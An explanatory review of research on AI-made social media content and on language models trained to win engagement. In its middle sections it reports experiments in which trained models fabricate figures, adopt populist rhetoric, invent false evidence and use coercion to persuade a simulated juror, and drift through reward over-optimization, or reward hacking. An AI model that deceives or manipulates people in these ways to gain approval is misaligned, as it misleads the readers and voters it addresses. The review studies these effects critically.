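- La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 9 million long Reddit comments and counted only those that their detector was almost certain about.
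- Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked posts by hand on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They found 400 of these posts with keywords such as "war" and "flood", and counted realistic fakes that a viewer might believe.

| Material | AI-made share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Images in posts on X about the American election, 2024 | 12% | *Synthetic Politics* |
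| Text of posts on X about the same election | 1.4% | *Synthetic Politics* |
| Images about the Canadian election, April 2025 | 5.9% | Livernoche and colleagues |
| Reddit comments, 2022–2024 | 8.5% in the highest month for any community | La Cava and colleagues |
| Images and videos on sensitive topics, August 2026 | 11% (realistic fakes only) | Rijsbosch and colleagues |

The methods and material differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Several are probably too low. In a test, the Canadian detector caught 78% of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones, so correcting for both errors would raise the estimate from 5.9% to about 6.6%. The figures also don't apply to whole platforms, and Rijsbosch and colleagues warn of this limit in their own.

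AI text seems to be less common where people argue. On Reddit, discussion communities had the least AI text, and it never exceeded 1.3% of comments in the politics community. On LinkedIn, the 20% of authors who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the 20% who used it least. Images may be different, since AI made up a much larger share of election images than of election text.

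In *Synthetic Politics*, 10% of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of the total. Among the accounts whose AI images spread most, 83% subscribed to X Premium, which X required for payouts. They may have been posting for money, but Premium also makes posts more prominent, so their images might have spread further for that reason alone.

### Do AI-made posts get more engagement?

Wu and colleagues compared 559,149 LinkedIn posts with others by the same author, so a popular author's large following could not explain the result. Their detector scored each post from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). A post that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5% more reactions and comments. Most of this gain came from length and from leaving out links. AI posts were also a little less positive, which slightly reduced their engagement, so the gain apparently did not come from making people angry. People may also turn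 to AI when they particularly want a post to succeed.

Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-made misleading posts on X got 12% more impressions, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts, after controlling for topic, tone and the author's follower count. But they were less often negative (61% compared with 72%) and about twice as likely to be about entertainment. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of misleading image posts as among such posts generally. The AI images spread mainly through likes, while real pictures with false captions drew relatively more replies and reposts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were succeeding by starting arguments.

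Both teams took their posts from Community Notes, X's system for letting users correct misleading posts. Users are unlikely to write a note on a post that hardly anyone has seen, so AI posts with few views are mostly missing. Livernoche and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting posts by keyword, and they found that AI images got fewer views than other images. Defamatory and hateful ones did especially badly, and politically harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fake news pictures did better than most other political AI images. However, the people who posted the most AI images generally had few followers, which may partly explain the low views.

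An image's format may matter more than whether AI made it. *The Meme Is the Message*, a study of 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 American election, reports that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-made, though AI-made memes got an extra boost. Republicans more often used AI images to attack opponents, while Democrats tended to use them to support their own side. The tools alone can't explain this difference, since both parties had the same ones.

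### What changed when AI arrived

No study isolates how much AI adds to the inflammatory content that people make for payouts. The closest research is on DC Weekly, a site whose operators wanted to spread propaganda rather than earn advertising money. Wack and colleagues compared its articles before and after September 20, 2023, when AI-written ones began to appear. After that date, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also focused more on crime and guns. A classifier's average confidence that an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the wars in Ukraine and Israel explained only part of the increase.

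The operators used AI to choose stories as well as write them. Text the model accidentally left in some articles shows that it had scored source stories for importance. Other leftover text mentions instructions to be cynical about the American government.

AI seems to have made DC Weekly more inflammatory, but there are other explanations. The operators began taking many more stories from Fox News at the same time, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison. An article about guns isn't necessarily angry, and the partisan articles the site had copied before may have been just as hostile.

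The Change.org study has a much stronger design. The site gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia, so Corpus and colleagues could compare how petitions changed in each place. Access to the tool added 54 words to the typical petition, which had been 110 words long. Independent raters found petitions from users with access better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to get ten signatures or a single comment. Petition writers usually care about one cause and don't try many others to see which does best, so the study tests whether AI makes a given message more engaging but provides little evidence about selection.

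Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, simulated a video platform where creators could use AI to plan their posts. They gave GPT-4's plans to none, a fifth, half or all of the creators, while the rest followed a fixed template. Viewers watched for about 9.7 seconds per video either way. Creators' income from viewers' gifts was 3.6% higher with the AI plans, but this difference was smaller than the typical variation between runs, and early adopters had no stable advantage. The researchers did not measure provocation, and the simulated viewers could react only in the ways the program allowed.

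### Crowding, fatigue and detection

*Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) assumes that people's attention is limited, so creators must compete for it. If farms double the number of posts and people read no more than before, the average post gets half the views, which reduces the profit from producing posts cheaply.

The effect on a feed's tone depends on which posts the new ones displace. Suppose people see 1,000 posts, of which 200 are inflammatory. Farms then fill 300 of those places, and 40% of their posts are inflammatory. If they displace other posts at random, the total number of inflammatory posts rises to 260. But if each farm post displaces one of the same kind, because the two compete for the same readers, the total stays at 200. None of the engagement comparisons above shows what people would have seen without the farms' posts.

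AI can also draw readers away from creators by answering their questions directly. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models publishers who divide their effort between information useful to everyone and material aimed at one side. When AI takes some of their general readers, publishers put less effort into widely useful information, because the remaining readers value it less relative to slanted material. This could make content more partisan even if nobody used AI to write it. The result is theoretical, though, and slanted content isn't necessarily hostile.

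Audiences may tire of AI posts. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into small online discussion groups and gave some of the groups AI writing tools. People with the tools wrote longer comments, but their groups used the "dislike" button more, and groups with two of the four tools rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality. TikTok leaves disliked views out of its payouts, but on other platforms such irritation may do little to reduce what creators earn.

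Platforms have their own reasons to limit mass production. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) uses a model to argue that uncontrolled AI content can distort a platform's mix of content and lower both engagement and profit. Futurism (2025) reported that nearly a tenth of YouTube's fastest-growing channels showed only AI-made material, and that YouTube had changed its payment rules to exclude "inauthentic" mass-produced videos.

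Such rules are hard to enforce. A platform can find copied text by searching for identical sentences. This would have worked on DC Weekly's early articles, but once AI was rewriting the stories, the researchers' searches for exact phrases found nothing. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI images and videos that still carried standard hidden markers of their origin, and the platforms labelled only 61% of them. Without such markers, platforms have to judge from the picture itself, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that detection programs became worse at this as image generators improved.

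## What happens when a language model is trained to win an audience?

An operator who picks the best of a hundred AI-written posts leaves the model unchanged and has to repeat the search for the next topic. If the operator instead fine-tunes the model on past winners, its later posts should start out closer to what the audience picked. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which the machine-learning conference ICML listed for 2026, tested how this kind of training affects a model's honesty and tone.

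### The experiment

El and Zou used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source and, for the posts, to also aim for as many likes as possible. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

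For each source, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each one. The audience was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character commented on the two messages and then picked the product to buy, the candidate to vote for or the post to like. The message that most characters picked was the winner.

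El and Zou trained the models in two ways. The simpler one, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), throws away the losing message and trains the model to reproduce the winner:

RFT loss = −E[log π(*w* | *a*)]

Here *a* is the source, *w* is the winning message with the reasoning that led to it, and π(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *w* when given *a*. E is the average over the training examples. Training reduces the loss by making the winning messages more probable.

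The other method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict what the characters said:

TFB loss = RFT loss − λ × E[log π(*t*₁ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂) + … + log π(*t*₂₀ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

The two messages are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the 20 comments are *t*₁ to *t*₂₀. The weight λ, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much the comments count. A comment can show that a customer liked one sentence and distrusted another, which isn't clear from knowing only which pitch won.

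### More wins, and usually more problems

Simulated readers then chose between messages from each trained model and its untrained version. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the test messages for five kinds of problem. Of the two after-training figures in the table, the first is for RFT and the second is for TFB.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
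| Sales: contests won | 50% | 50.1% / 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% / 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% / 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% / 2.60% |
| Elections: contests won | 50% | 52.4% / 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% / 54.9% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% / 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% / 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% / 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% / 6.41% |
| Posts: contests won | 50% | 55.4% / 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% / 52.4% |
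| Posts: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% / 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% / 5.53% |
| Posts: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% / 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% / 1.37% |

The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, while Llama's fell. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the same sentence means that the trained Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split, not that its posts got 7.5% more likes.

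Disinformation also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the source, so a slander that contained no numbers would not have counted. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. An error like that matters in a news report, but it probably wouldn't make anyone angrier.

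Some of the other figures paired in the abstract come from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama trained with TFB, but both increases come from Qwen trained with RFT, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. The sales figures both come from Llama, but the 6.3% gain in sales is from RFT and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from TFB.

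Winning and misbehaving are less closely linked than the title suggests. Under RFT, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15, while its sales barely improved. Llama's posts won more often but contained fewer invented numbers. El and Zou report strong correlations between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case has at most three data points (the untrained model and its two trained versions). They also did not train a model on randomly chosen messages, so they cannot separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

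### Populist campaign statements

The share of campaign statements containing populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to about 25% for Llama, which is the result closest to inflammatory content. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new wording includes an enemy, and Rathje and colleagues found that people shared real posts about the other party much more.

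GPT-4o judged whether a statement used charged populist language such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which is a broader category than this example suggests. It might therefore have counted a cheerful promise to fight for the people of Ohio but not a hostile remark about immigrants that lacked such language. El and Zou acknowledge that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment, but they treat it as a problem when a model adopts it only because it wins approval.

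The increases are also small. The largest was 3.3 percentage points, and two independent samples of 1,024 statements could differ by up to about 4 points by chance. The uncertainty here is probably somewhat lower, because both versions of a model wrote about the same candidates.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, whose characters each had only a randomly chosen age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home instead of a biography. The repeat strengthens the populism result, because populist rhetoric rose again for both models and both training methods, by an average of 19%, compared with 10% for the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose on average. But disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

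In the second round, training Qwen with TFB increased the share of posts with invented numbers by 77%, down from 188.6% in the first, entirely because the starting point was different. The trained model invented numbers in 4.79% of posts in both rounds, but the untrained model's rate rose from 1.66% to 2.70%. The audience could not have caused that rise, because that model had not been trained on its choices. Llama's apparent improvement shrank for the same reason. Its TFB version ended at about 5.6% in both rounds, but the untrained model started at 5.86% in the second round instead of 7.78%.

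### Simulated readers and real ones

An audience played by one AI model may favour text that people wouldn't. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI selected posts from three social media platforms and favoured more polarised ones even when the prompt was neutral. If GPT-4o-mini has the same preference when it plays a voter, it could reward populist statements that real voters would find tiresome. It might also favour text that resembles its own, which El and Zou mention as a possible explanation for some of the gains from text feedback.

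GPT-4o, which judged the harm, is another possible source of error. El and Zou compared its verdicts with human ones on 20 examples of each problem, and the verdicts matched on 18 for populism but only 16 for unsafe encouragement. The ranges for the harm figures come from running GPT-4o three times, so they do not show how much retraining the models would change the results.

Real people judged only the sales task. El and Zou paid 40 people to compare pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after training with text feedback. Participants who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, but up to 19 people judged each pair, so a few unusually good pitches could account for much of the lead.

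This shows that a simulated audience can teach a model to write pitches that real people prefer. It doesn't show that people preferred the invented parts, since only a few percent of pitches contained any. Participants saw only the two pitches, so they couldn't check them against the product. El and Zou note that real users may know enough to punish a fabrication.

Nobody has tested the election and social media results on people in this way. Neither of the two checks on the posts measured anger or hostility, so the posts could have become much angrier or friendlier without affecting the results. The simulated readers chose which post to like. On X, people mostly liked posts that matched their values but often replied to ones that didn't, so a model trained on replies might learn to be more provocative than one trained on likes.

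### Persuading a simulated juror

There seems to be no direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* so far. The closest follow-up is by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, who trained models to persuade one listener. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion adjustable numbers played the prosecutor, and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue from a fixed list of evidence, and after each turn the juror gave its estimated probability of convicting. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

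reward = probability after the third turn − probability at the start

For jurors who began at 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The prosecutors also went from inventing about one false claim per trial to more than six, and they became pushier, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Both models also made up more claims when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

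This supports El and Zou's broader concern. The effect was larger, and the definition of fabrication was clearer because the judge could compare each claim with the list of evidence. But the juror was still an AI, and the same model also checked the arguments for misconduct. The study also measured coercion and falsehood rather than anger.

Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 trials to see which tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation, coercion and false information had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward depended only on how far the juror's belief moved, not on whether the tactic was honest.

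The models could not always identify claims they had made up. When the researchers showed a model a false claim and asked whether it was accurate, later versions made more mistakes than earlier ones did on the same claims. Training a model to detect fabrications made it nearly perfect at detecting them but barely changed how many dishonest tactics it used. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but it also made the models much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty.

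### A model that learned from clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to suggest new wordings for an advertiser's text and tested at scale. The model's reward came from the click-through rate, the share of times Facebook users click on an advertisement when they are shown it.

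Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience, so Meta could attribute a difference in clicks to the words. From this history, the researchers built about 7 million pairs, each with a better and a worse text, and trained a reward model to score them. If the two texts in a pair have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model assumes that

chance that text 1 gets the higher click-through rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

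Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of the pairs it hadn't been trained on, only a little better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues then trained AdLlama to write texts that scored well.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Meta randomly gave some of them AdLlama and the rest a model that had only learned to imitate well-written advertisements. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which suggests that they liked what it wrote.

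This is evidence that training on engagement can raise engagement, and it is much better evidence than a simulation. It provides little evidence about side effects, because the researchers did not report whether the texts had become less accurate or more provocative. AdLlama also went through only one round of training, on the past performance of human-written texts, so it did not learn from reactions to its own advertisements. A model would learn from reactions to its own output if an operator kept retraining it on whatever earned the most.

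### Pushing a learned reward too far

Goodhart's law applies to reward models too. As training continues, the language model increasingly produces texts that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. Engineers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

In an invented example, *d* is how far training has moved the model from where it started. The reward model predicts a gain of 4*d*, but the real gain is 4*d* − *d*². At *d* = 2, the predicted gain is 8 and the real gain is 4, its maximum. At *d* = 4, the real gain has fallen to zero, but the predicted gain has risen to 16, so someone who watched only the prediction would keep training.

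Jiang and colleagues saw something similar. AdLlama's score kept rising, but after a certain point its texts became irrelevant or repetitive. They limited the problem with two penalties:

objective = reward score − β × distance from the starting model − α × length of the text

The weights β and α set the strength of each penalty. The second penalty was needed because the model tended to write longer and longer texts. The researchers also scored the texts with another reward model, trained on different data, and had people compare a small number of them. They used both checks to choose a version of AdLlama from before the quality declined.

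A much smaller project shows what can happen with a cruder reward. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a model with half a billion adjustable numbers to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. They scored existing posts by

engagement = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

and subtracted the author's usual score, so that famous users would not dominate. Before that subtraction, a post with 20 angry replies and no likes scores 80, the same as one with 80 likes and no replies.

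During training, a new post earned a high reward if it closely resembled an old one that had done well. No readers reacted to the model's posts. For about the first 80 steps, the model produced varied posts. After about 100 steps, all eight of its attempts at each article were identical and consisted of the headline and a link. The training method compares attempts with each other, so identical attempts gave the model nothing to learn from, and it kept producing posts of this kind.

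Krishnan and Evans added penalties for repetition and copying, but together these outweighed the rewards, and the model began repeating its own instructions. After they weakened the penalties and changed the instructions, it wrote complete posts with many emojis and hashtags. They tested it on only six articles and had not yet measured how its posts would do on Bluesky. They warn that a model trained on engagement alone may learn to write sensational or controversial posts, but they report no failures of that kind. Over-optimization pushes a model towards whatever the reward wrongly favors, which might be quarrelsome posts or strings of hashtags.

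### Votes on Reddit

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) measured toxicity after training models on popularity. They trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities to predict whether a comment's score would be at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They then used these predictions to train six language models, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

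With ordinary prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in the sixth. For example, the average toxicity of Falcon-7B's answers fell from 0.068 to 0.038. With Reddit conversations, toxicity rose in three models and fell in three. This is evidence that a popularity reward doesn't always make a model more toxic. The text the model trains on also seems to matter.

Reddit's votes may be part of the reason. Readers can vote a comment down, so the author of an insult can lose points, whereas an angry reply on X increases the engagement count. The models were also small and mostly old, and the Reddit data excluded explicit content.

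Truthfulness fared worse, with all six models becoming more likely to repeat common misconceptions after training with ordinary prompts. Factuality improved in three of the six models trained on Reddit conversations, although Scott and Roberts say it declined in every condition. The decline with ordinary prompts is still concerning because those models never saw a Reddit comment and could only have learned the habit through the reward.

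Scott and Roberts made their reward model better at predicting votes by also giving it each comment's community and time of posting. But training Falcon-1B with this version raised its toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100, while training with the simpler reward model had lowered it to 0.041. Knowing that a community is popular helps to predict votes, but it doesn't help much to identify a good reply.

### Why advertisements might drift less than posts

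AdLlama may have avoided the problems in El and Zou's simulations because it starts from text that an advertiser has written, and nothing it suggests appears on Facebook until the advertiser selects it. A bookshop owner is unlikely to approve an attack on a political party, however many clicks it might bring, because the shop's name will be on it. The reward model was also trained on advertisements that businesses had been willing to publish, and presumably few of those were hostile.

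A click on an advertisement also differs from a reply. Hours of argument under a post can earn its author money, but an advertiser usually wants a sale. Jiang and colleagues describe click-through rate as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure well. An ad that attracts angry clicks from people who buy nothing would be a poor investment, and a false claim about a product can lead to refunds or legal trouble.

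In a simulated online marketplace described in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants invented product features when lying carried no penalty and were more restrained when complaints reduced their sales. Merely describing the penalty in the prompt did not have the same effect. Creators and content farms often face no comparable penalty.

Being short probably gives advertisements little protection by itself. Headlines are even shorter, and Sudhir (2026), in *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why*, says that models trained only on engagement often drift towards clickbait. Sudhir's slides, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026), describe data from more than 32,000 tests in which the website Upworthy compared headlines and pictures for the same story. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, a model that also learned hypotheses about why some headlines beat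 others used less clickbait and exaggeration than one with standard fine-tuning. Human judges preferred its headlines, by 38% to 31.5%.

Human review may explain more, but it only helps if the reviewer objects to provocation. A content farm's operator could check every post by hand and still publish the most inflammatory one. El and Zou found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service refused to train GPT-4o-mini on their election task but accepted their sales and social media tasks, so its checks would not have stopped someone from training a model to write posts that win likes.

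## What happens when popular posts become training data?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, models wrote messages and learned from which ones an audience chose. Popularity can also influence a model without any reward if developers use votes or likes to choose its pretraining text.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. GPT-2 therefore learned mostly from the linked pages, not from Reddit comments. This low threshold would exclude pages that nobody liked without favouring viral ones. GPT-2's training text had a higher proportion of toxic documents than C4, another large collection of web pages, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that a model trained on C4 was slightly less toxic than GPT-2. But C4's makers had filtered out offensive pages,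 so this doesn't show that Reddit's voters preferred toxic ones.

Anthropic later used votes as a substitute for human judgments of quality. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), its researchers took pairs of Reddit conversations that differed only in the last comment and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They used these pairs in the early training of a reward model. For answers on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the label was

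score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, and one with 15 scores 5. Each further point takes roughly twice as many upvotes, so a viral answer gains little from its last thousand upvotes. The researchers also limited the Reddit data to communities they considered high-quality.

Developers now seem to rely more on filters and quality ratings than on votes. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) says large pretraining projects depend on curated and filtered collections. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rate text on four qualities and used it to choose 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 260 billion. A model trained on the text rated most educational performed about as well as one trained for 50% longer on randomly selected text.

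AI companies rarely publish what their training text contains, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from social media. X is an obvious source of posts with popularity counts attached. In 2024, X added a setting, on by default, that let xAI train its chatbot Grok on users' public posts. There seems to be no public account of how much of Grok's training text comes from X, or whether popular posts are given more weight.

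### The "Brain Rot" experiment

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025; since revised) is the most direct test of training on popular posts. The researchers took four models that had already learned to follow instructions and pretrained them further on Twitter posts. One version of each model trained on posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 reactions, such as likes and replies, and the other on posts longer than 100 tokens with no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and each model went through its set three times. They then briefly fine-tuned all the models on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

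The researchers tested reasoning with school science questions, asking the models to think step by step. They measured safety with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means the model complied more. The psychopathy score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions in which the model picked a response typical of that trait. Each cell in the table gives the score before the extra pretraining, after training on the long unpopular posts, and after training on the short popular ones.

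| Model | Reasoning | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 / 72.1 / 57.2 | 61.4 / 68.0 / 88.8 | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 / 88.0 / 83.5 | 37.8 / 43.2 / 44.4 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.3 / 38.1 / 31.4 | 67.0 / 71.2 / 88.0 | 9.5 / 4.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 89.9 / 90.3 / 86.4 | 23.2 / 39.0 / 46.4 | 21.5 / 0.8 / 2.1 |

In every row, the short popular posts produced a worse score than the long unpopular ones. The size of the difference varies widely, though, and only Llama had the alarming psychopathy result. Qwen 3's psychopathy score fell from 21.5 to about 2 even after training on popular posts.

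Training Llama on posts that nobody had reacted to also raised its psychopathy score, from 2.2 to 39.7, about half the rise seen with popular posts. With equal amounts of each, Llama scored 29.4, lower than with no popular posts at all, so the score did not rise steadily with the share of popular posts. Reasoning, however, got steadily worse as that share rose.

Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, but Xing and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a version with 70 billion parameters. It lost 5 points on the harder science questions when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. They did not report results for that model trained on other posts, so some of the loss could come from the extra pretraining itself. Training settings also matter. When the researchers made each adjustment to Llama 3 8B a tenth as large, the gap between models trained on the two sets of posts shrank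 from 19 points to 4 at finding information in long texts.

### Popularity or length?

The main comparison changes both the popularity and the length of the posts, so the researchers also trained Llama on posts chosen by popularity alone or by length alone. They added two more comparisons, one with randomly chosen posts and one with pages from C4. The retrieval score measures how well the model finds information in long texts.

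| Extra training text | Reasoning | Retrieval | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Posts with over 500 reactions | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Posts with no reactions | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Short posts | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Long posts | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |

Popularity affected reasoning more than length did, with a gap of 16.6 points between popular and unpopular posts compared with 10.0 between short and long ones. On AdvBench, length had a much larger effect than popularity (28.6 points compared with 6.4). According to the paper's abstract, popularity is a better indicator of the damage than length, but this holds for reasoning and not for the other two tests.

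The AdvBench results give little reason to think that popular posts make a model dangerous. Llama complied with harmful requests less after training on popular posts of every length than after training on ordinary web pages. It complied more after training on random posts, of which fewer than 3% had over 500 reactions and about half were short. In another comparison, the researchers had a GPT model separate high-quality posts from junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. Llama's risk score rose to 84.4 after training on the junk and to 83.8 after training on the high-quality posts.

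The reasoning result is more convincing. Training on random posts harmed reasoning as much as training on C4 pages, so the posts' origin on Twitter doesn't explain why popular ones did more harm. Popularity was only weakly correlated with length, so it probably wasn't just another measure of length. Much of the decline came from models answering without working through the problem. This accounted for 75% of the wrong answers after training on short popular posts, but only 30% after training on short posts chosen without regard to popularity. This may be because popular posts tend to state a conclusion without giving reasons.

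Some decline in test scores is normal when a finished model gets more pretraining. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) gave Llama 3 8B about 69 million tokens of ordinary text from fields such as law and medicine, and most of its scores fell. A version they called the Scientific Scholar dropped from 53.0% to 46.5% on science and mathematics questions.

No independent replication of the Brain Rot study seems to have appeared. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reused the study's data and tests, but did so to evaluate a method for picking good training examples from a pool that was 90% junk.

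### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues first had the damaged Llama criticise and redo its own answers, which led to more errors. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini provided the criticism instead, Llama eventually skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. However, GPT-4o-mini was also supplying some of the logic and facts.

They then increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 5,000 to 50,000. The larger set contained nearly five times as many tokens as the popular posts. The gap with the original model narrowed from 20.0 points to 17.3 on reasoning, from 22.9 to 9 on retrieval and from 27.4 to 17.4 on AdvBench. Further pretraining on C4 or on long unpopular posts helped less.

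The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply ingrained. The original model is a demanding standard to compare against, though, since training on C4 alone lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points. Companies also do far more fine-tuning than the researchers did before they release a model, and they normally do it after pretraining. Xing and colleagues added the posts to a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the posts may have undone some of its safety training, which would not have happened if they had been added earlier.

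### What a psychopathy score means

The scores come from TRAIT, a test that describes a situation and offers four possible responses, two of which reflect the trait being measured. Xing and colleagues argue that this is better than asking a model to describe itself, and they cite the finding by TRAIT's developers that results held up when the questions were reworded. But a model that picks a callous answer on a test may not treat users callously, and a model that has become worse at reasoning may also have become worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

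A model's score can also depend heavily on its instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained to become unsafe when an invented word appeared in its instructions. The model scored low on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) without the word, and near the top of the scale on all three with it. TRAIT therefore measures how a model answers under particular instructions, and the model may behave differently elsewhere.

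### Were the popular posts inflammatory?

Xing and colleagues did not select posts for anger, but they later ran classifiers on a sample of 5,000 from each set. The short popular posts averaged 0.016 for anger, compared with 0.003 for the long unpopular ones, and 0.052 for toxicity, compared with 0.031. Negative sentiment was about three times as high in the popular posts. This fits Milli's finding that engagement ranking favours angry tweets, though most of the popular posts were evidently not angry.

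Hostility does not explain the personality results very well. The posts that GPT labelled as junk were also more toxic than the high-quality ones, by a wider margin (0.054 compared with 0.017). Yet Llama scored higher on agreeableness and lower on narcissism after training on the junk than after training on the high-quality posts, although it also scored higher on psychopathy. Xing and colleagues say their analysis can't isolate the effect of any particular kind of content.

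The posts date from 2021 to 2023, so most appeared before X began paying creators. The study shows that choosing posts by popularity can produce worse training text, particularly for reasoning. It does not test whether payouts make that text worse, or whether angry viral posts do more damage than cheerful ones.

### Does a hostile tone carry over?

Studies that directly changed the amount of hostile text in the training data give clearer evidence. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found that models trained on C4 with toxic pages removed wrote less toxic text, and that stricter filters tended to reduce toxicity further. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), training on detoxified text cut the rate of toxic words in a model's answers by 40% in one test, from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens.

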